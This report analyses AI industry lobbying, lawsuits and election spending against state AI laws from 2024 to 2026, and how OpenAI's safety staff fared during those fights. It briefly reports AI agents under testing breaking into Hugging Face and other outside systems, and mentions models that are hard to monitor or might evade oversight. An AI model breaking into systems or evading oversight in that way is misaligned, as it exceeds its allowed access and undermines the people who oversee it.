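Legislators did replace it, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law gives consumers certain rights, and requires transparency and documentation, when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months later than the old law would have. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature*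 (2026) reported that legislators left out the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged.

The lawsuit may have hurried the legislators, but Polis had been urging them to revise the law for two years. He had also supported the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The new law may leave xAI with little to sue over, but the case was still open in June.

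xAI did worse in California, where a law known as AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. xAI sued in late 2025 under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. It claims that the data it has collected from others is now a trade secret, as described in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law. In March a federal judge refused to block enforcement because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The judge criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

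xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July the free-speech organisation behind the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) filed a brief on the other side, arguing that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems. CAIDP expected a ruling later in the year.

The California case matters most for frontier safety because a ruling that the state may not require even a summary of training data would encourage companies to challenge the disclosure rules in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act too. While xAI was suing over the California law, Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply with it, according to CAIDP.

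xAI's third case is about a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and argued that it restricted too much lawful speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

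On 4 September, the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after it passed before suing. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge also found no irreparable harm to the company but did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

One company brought all three cases, so they are weak evidence about the whole industry. Companies that block new AI laws can still be sued under older ones. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. They alleged that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

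In November the Justice Department formed a second AI task force, this one to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Two camps and their money

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, as quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The figure combines money from two networks with opposing goals and leaves out state races, including the California races that Meta's super PACs focused on.

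Leading the Future, the super PAC that investors and OpenAI president Greg Brockman have backed since 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First, founded a few months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit connected with the super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company made its donation on the condition that the non-profit not spend its money on elections.

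That condition limits Anthropic's role less than it might seem. Between April and June, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm. Even if all of that came from other donors, Anthropic's gift could have paid for the non-profit's other work, freeing their money for the election. The condition also may not have covered everything Anthropic gave.

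Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First's main super PAC. Anthropic's staff probably gave most of it, but at least some OpenAI employees gave money to oppose a group that their own president was funding. Political spending by a company or its executives therefore does not always reflect what its employees want.

Published totals for the election differ mostly because they cover different things. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million for AI and cryptocurrency super PACs combined. Of that, $170 million was crypto money, which leaves about $80 million for AI, the same as the tracker's figure.

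| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | AI and crypto super PACs | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, in all races for Congress | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, in primaries only | Sledge |
| About $23 million | The same two networks, for and against Alex Bores | Stan |
| $21.3 million | The same two networks, for and against Alex Bores | Sledge |

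Leading the Future had over $51 million in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026), and $31.5 million at the end of June. It transferred $20 million to its own Republican and Democratic arms in between, so the fall doesn't show how much it had spent on candidates. Bloomberg Law reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million, while Stan reports $25 million each. Both figures could be right if the April report covered only their most recent donations.

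### The Bores primary

The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's first target had lost, but not to an opponent of regulation. It is unclear whether the group's advertisements caused his defeat, since Bores had nearly twice as much AI money on his side as against him. Voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

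Stan's figures for the race add up to about $23 million, while Sledge's total, based on federal election records, is $21.3 million. The two may have used different dates or counted different affiliated groups. Even by the lower figure, this race accounted for 42% of what the networks spent on primaries.

The race might still discourage legislators elsewhere from sponsoring AI bills, but less than if Public First had stayed out, because they would have seen $15 million go toward helping Bores as well as $8 million toward defeating him. State legislatures had not stopped pursuing AI bills by June. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are*, described states as increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warnings.

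### November

After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen said companies had underestimated how much people hated AI data centres and feared for their jobs.

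The biggest exception was South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Democrats won control of Congress, helped by anger over data centres, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

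In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost, including Public First's own. Republicans did badly that night, which is enough to explain many of these defeats, so Public First oversimplified when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Support from AI companies was evidently not enough to save a candidate, and in South Carolina it gave the opponent a nickname to use against the candidate.

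OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. By contrast, crypto's main super PAC, Fairshake, which pioneered the strategy that Leading the Future copied, claimed to have backed winners in about 92% of its races. White points out that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI groups also won the safe races, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

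Supporting a certain winner can still be useful, because the new member may remember the help when a bill comes up. A win rate doesn't measure that. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, so it could threaten sponsors of the next round of bills.

### The price of overriding state laws

A friendlier Congress was useful to Leading the Future mainly because only Congress can pass a law that overrides state AI rules. The 2025 attempt to pass one would have suspended those rules for ten years without replacing them with federal safety rules. Every major 2026 proposal described here required something in return.

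In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A few days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill with four House colleagues. For three years, the bill would override state laws on developing AI models, but not those on how people use them.

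The duties in the draft closely resemble those in California's SB 53, and the draft uses the same revenue threshold for developers and the same casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk. Each developer would have to publish a safety framework that covers how it protects its models from theft, responds to incidents and manages the risks of models it uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

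The draft's penalties go well beyond California's. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, while the draft allows up to $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. The draft would also override the California training-data law that xAI had failed to block in court.

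In 2025 OpenAI asked for protection from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The June draft offered that protection only with binding duties and large fines. It was closer to Amodei's proposal that Congress make companies disclose their safety testing.

Some of the strongest objections came from safety groups. According to Roll Call, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum set by existing state laws into a federal maximum. His group paid for advertisements in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little in exchange for the states' powers. He wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts".

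More proposals followed, including the FRONTIER Act in July and a Senate draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms of the Senate draft, which Reuters learned from two aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

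The Senate draft's power to block a release resembles a rule that companies had spent two years resisting in the states. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but that rule did not survive in either state. The Senate version is stronger because the government could judge the risk first, a decision the state bills would have left to the developer.

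Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar led the talks. Cruz had led the Senate's rewrite of the ten-year ban in 2025, and Thune was the Republican majority leader. Klobuchar, a Democrat, insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who would run the tests, so companies could still hope to weaken the terms. Cruz had also already cancelled one committee session on the bill before the August recess.

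In November Trahan made another proposal, which would keep state laws stronger than the federal rules. A separate proposal by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy would do the same. Under either, a company would have to obey the new federal rules and could still face stricter ones in California or New York. Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December.

### Whether resistance paid

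Opponents of AI safety rules got quite a lot of what they wanted in the states. They helped stop SB 1047, and California and New York eventually adopted milder laws. Colorado's law was narrowed and delayed. Levy found the same pattern more widely, as legislators dropped broad bills that governors had vetoed or derailed and introduced more targeted ones. Some of the new bills still covered what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

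Delay is also worth more to an AI developer than to a chemical company, because several generations of models can reach the market while legislators rewrite a bill. The veto of SB 1047 alone may therefore have been worth all the money companies spent opposing it. Nobody knows how much they spent, or whether Newsom would have vetoed the bill without their opposition.

Resistance achieved much less in Congress. In mid-2025 Congress was considering whether to suspend state rules and get nothing in return. By September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care and a government power to block models in exchange for suspending them, and two of the November proposals would have imposed federal rules without overriding stronger state laws. Companies that had opposed a fairly mild state law in 2024 might have been better off accepting it, if it had satisfied the demand for regulation.

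But it might not have done so, because the demand grew for other reasons. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August report by the evaluator METR. Other developers' models also got into outside systems during tests that summer. These incidents came too late to explain the June draft, which already had large fines, but they could well explain why, by September, senators were discussing a power to block releases. However, the Senate draft had different authors, who may have wanted that power all along.

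The anger over data centres had little to do with catastrophic risk, but it made AI a subject on which candidates could win or lose votes, and it brought together people who could later campaign on other AI issues. In the three-stage model, the incidents and the data centres both reduced the organising cost, but by then companies had already chosen to fight.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary political pressure also mattered. Trahan had faced strong criticism over preemption before publishing the June draft, and safety groups then advertised in her state. By November she was proposing to keep stronger state laws. The Democrats' victory may have helped, because members who wanted strict rules could now expect more votes in the next Congress and had less reason to trade away the states' powers.

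The election spending probably did not cause this change by itself, since voters had other reasons to dislike AI companies. But it clearly failed to prevent the change, and it gave the companies' opponents a reason to raise money of their own. Public First began as a response to Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC. The industry's first $100 million therefore helped create a better-funded opponent, which will still be there when Congress returns to these bills in 2027.

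## Safety staff and safety effort inside AI companies during the political fights, 2024 to 2026

If companies under threat become rigid and stop listening to their safety staff, this should be easier to see at AI companies than at car makers, because AI researchers often disagree with their employers in public. Most of the evidence is about OpenAI, which has been central to nearly every political fight and has had more public disputes with its staff than its rivals have had with theirs.

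### Employees who supported SB 1047

On 9 September 2024, before Governor Newsom had decided whether to sign SB 1047, about 120 current and former employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signers included Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, and the head of legal at xAI.

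OpenAI had come out against the bill less than three weeks earlier. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that this surprised some of its long-serving staff, who thought the bill fairly mild. But Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent employees a note encouraging them to sign the statement if they wanted to, which suggests the company was not pressing staff to support its position.

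This disagreement was about the bill, so the threat of regulation clearly caused it. Staff could speak freely, but they didn't change the company's position. One former employee told Lapowsky that the policy team had become "like a bulldog, attacking bills that people actually supported".

In August 2024, OpenAI put its global policy team under Chris Lehane, a political strategist who had helped the cryptocurrency industry defeat its opponents. He replaced Anna Makanju, who had led the company's friendlier approach to legislators. The same former employee said Lehane's growing influence was part of the reason some safety-focused staff left.

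This is the closest match at any AI company to the prediction that lobbyists gain influence during a fight and safety staff lose it. But the account depends on one anonymous source, and OpenAI says it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane formally took over. Lehane also first consulted for OpenAI before the bill was introduced, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

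### Researchers who had already left

The day after OpenAI announced its opposition, two former employees wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they said they were "disappointed but not surprised" and accused the company of using "scare tactics". They had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely. By their account, it had threatened departing staff with the loss of shares worth millions of dollars unless they gave up the right to criticise it. They also said it had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures and fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns.

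OpenAI did these things before it publicly opposed SB 1047, so its campaign against the bill can't have caused them. They may have made the bill stricter. According to The Markup, legislators widened the bill's whistleblower protections on the advice of an Assembly committee in June 2024, soon after AI workers had published a letter and Vox had reported on OpenAI's treatment of its staff. A researcher who knew only that the bill got tougher and safety staff were unhappy in the same year could easily conclude that the bill caused the unhappiness.

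Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI and one of the letter's two signers, estimated that the company had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans) when the exodus began, and only about 16 by August 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that safety staff were "sort of individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products.

That October, Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for such AI, left as well, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Brundage complained about limits on what researchers could publish. Unnamed sources told Fortune, for its report on his departure (2024), that staff had only nine days to test the safety of a version of GPT-4o before its launch. It seems much more likely that a product deadline caused the short testing period than that a California bill did.

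Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, made a similar complaint. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. This dispute was about research on AI's economic effects, and fear of bad publicity about jobs explains it at least as well as fear of regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Lapowsky that the company relies on technical input when it forms policy positions, and said the economists' work was rigorous.

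### A serving leader criticises the subpoenas

In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote on X about OpenAI's subpoena. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was responsible for promoting the company's stated aim of benefiting humanity. He replied that he was possibly risking his "whole career" and that "this doesn't seem great", Goldman reported. He added that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" and could have engaged productively on a bill like SB 53.

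About four months later OpenAI disbanded his team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* notes that the company described the change as routine. Achiam left in July 2026 after nearly nine years and reportedly told staff that no single incident had led him to leave, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company*.

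There is no direct evidence that OpenAI retaliated against Achiam, though the sequence of events could be read that way. Newsom had already signed SB 53 when Achiam spoke, so the criticism could no longer hurt OpenAI's lobbying over the bill. Achiam also stayed at OpenAI for another nine months.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that "almost nobody" working there knew about tactics like the subpoenas, in a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*. If Adler was right, lawyers and policy staff could fight a bill's supporters without first having to persuade the researchers.

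### Staff against their president's super PAC

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival, Guardrails Alliance, by July 2026.

One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that, or 93%, and another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Alex Bores. He said that years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. He was not the only dissenter. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores a total of $86,000 directly, and seventeen gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, who was also running for Congress, according to Mission Local.

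Anthropic's staff gave more, and they supported the same side as their employer. They had made 302 donations, worth over $880,000, by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The article's average of a little over $12,500 per donor implies about 70 donors.

OpenAI employees also pressed Lehane directly about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May 2026, one of them told Transformer (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). Staff were also unhappy that the company supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability.

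On 1 June OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that employees were free to donate as they liked. Around the same time it dropped its support for SB 3444 and endorsed a much stricter Illinois bill, SB 315. SB 315, now law, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns and send them monthly updates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

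This is the best evidence against the claim that political fights sideline safety advocates. The threat of regulation had led the company's president to fund a political campaign, and staff responded by arguing harder and apparently won a concession. It is still uncertain how much they influenced the change. Experts had told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI gave up little by abandoning it. By then OpenAI also had a use for the state laws, which it was proposing as a model for federal rules.

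The statement also didn't settle who was behind the super PAC. Nathan Leamer, who runs its advertising affiliate, had told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money. Leamer may have been thinking of Brockman, but if even people running the campaign confused Brockman with OpenAI, employees had good reason to ask whether the company was involved.

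### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the third, Jasmine Wang, as a programme manager.

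OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised the researchers' work and said the company does not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI did not specify the policies or the information involved, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

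The three replied on 8 October in a joint letter and in separate posts:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, had not acted on her request to remove it, and heard from her within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.
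- Balesni was working across companies on keeping models monitorable, meaning that people can still check what the models are doing. The letter says Balesni kept managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

They also denied leaking information, which The Information published on 1 September, about how hard OpenAI's newest model was to monitor. All three had posted in September about safety or slowing frontier development.

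Both accounts could be partly true. The letter says OpenAI was writing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", so someone could have broken a rule while sincerely trying to follow it. The researchers have given more detail than the company, but they also have their reputations to defend, and no outside reviewer has examined the evidence.

The threat of regulation may have contributed to the dismissals, though neither side has linked them to a bill. Senators were discussing a power to block unsafe models, and OpenAI could expect lawsuits over the break-in, so it had reason to worry about leaks. Commercial secrecy explains the dismissals at least as well. The leaked details concerned the design of a new model, which would interest competitors, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Balesni blamed the company's "near-term interests" in general.

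The researchers warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the firings to limit METR's access. We have only the researchers' word for the fear, but it is plausible whatever OpenAI's motive for the firings was. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are still safe, and may avoid them all. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's requests, which include placing outside safety auditors inside the company.

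Two resignations that autumn add a little evidence. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's complaint is consistent with safety staff losing influence, but it doesn't identify lobbying as the reason. Coxon's complaint is harder to blame on a fight against regulation, because Anthropic had mostly supported regulation. Competition between the two companies could explain both complaints.

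### Safety effort company by company

If fighting regulation draws effort away from safety, the companies that fought hardest should have done less voluntary safety work, or cut it back during the fights. The table compares companies' political positions with the history of their published safety frameworks.

| Company | Position on regulation | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable to the amended SB 1047; supported SB 53; opposed the ten-year ban on state rules | Published September 2023; loosened February 2026 |
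| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; sought protection from state rules in 2025; backed Illinois's SB 315 in 2026 | Published December 2023; loosened in part April 2025 |
| Google | Criticised SB 1047; wanted federal law to override state rules | Published May 2024; extended September 2025 |
| Meta | Criticised SB 1047; backed the ten-year ban | Published February 2025 |
| xAI | Its founder praised SB 1047; sued over three state AI laws in 2025 and 2026 | Draft February 2025; full version August 2025 |

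Meta published its framework late, four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, when the pressure from California was weaker. The more likely reason for the timing is that companies had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris that February. The delay also fits the idea that opponents of regulation do less, but this is a weaker explanation.

In the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It published the revision when federal regulation looked unlikely, a month after asking the White House for protection from state rules. That timing fits the hopeful expectation that companies improve safety when they face a threat of regulation, as did the timing of DuPont's cuts to its research on CFC substitutes.

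In February 2026, weeks after California's disclosure law, SB 53, took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready, and promised regular public reports on risk instead. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors went ahead. OpenAI also referred to rivals when it revised its safety policy, so competition is the simplest explanation for both changes.

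Google criticised SB 1047 and, with Meta, funds a super PAC for California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). In September 2025 it also extended its safety framework to cover manipulation and models that might resist human control. A company can evidently fight a bill while adding to its safety policies, though written policies cost far less than delaying a product.

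Outside testing doesn't clearly distinguish the two sides either. On 29 August 2024, the day California's Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval, the federal AI Safety Institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test new models before release. The agreement may have helped OpenAI's case against the bill, but Anthropic, which cautiously favoured the bill, signed one too. OpenAI later brought in METR after the Hugging Face break-in, which would have called for an investigation even if no legislature had been considering a bill.

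Five companies are too few to show the average effect of a political fight, especially when they differed before it began. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over how to develop AI safely, when no state was considering a frontier safety bill. Companies can also move between groups. Musk had praised SB 1047, according to the forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, and xAI was suing California a little over a year later. The comparison can still rule out simple claims, such as that every company that resists regulation weakens its safety framework, or that every company that supports regulation keeps its framework intact.

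Following OpenAI over time avoids some of these problems, and OpenAI is the only one of the five with much information available about safety staff. Turnover among the people in charge of catastrophic risk has been high. In 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up its Preparedness team, to another research job, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. A later head of the team, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, chose to become an intern on a healthcare project, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The company then put safety governance under a committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who left in July 2026.

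The heads of ethics and safety systems also left that summer, as did a former chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer. Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a source who described the departures as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders before the share sale. Safety staff may have suffered from a reorganisation focused mainly on selling to businesses.

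The order of events suggests that commercial pressure and secrecy weakened OpenAI's safety staff more than the political fight did. If the fight had been the main cause, their position should have improved somewhat once OpenAI became friendlier to regulation, but most of these departures and all three dismissals came after it had endorsed the Illinois bill. However, the effects of earlier fights could have taken time to appear, and Brockman's super PAC was still campaigning.
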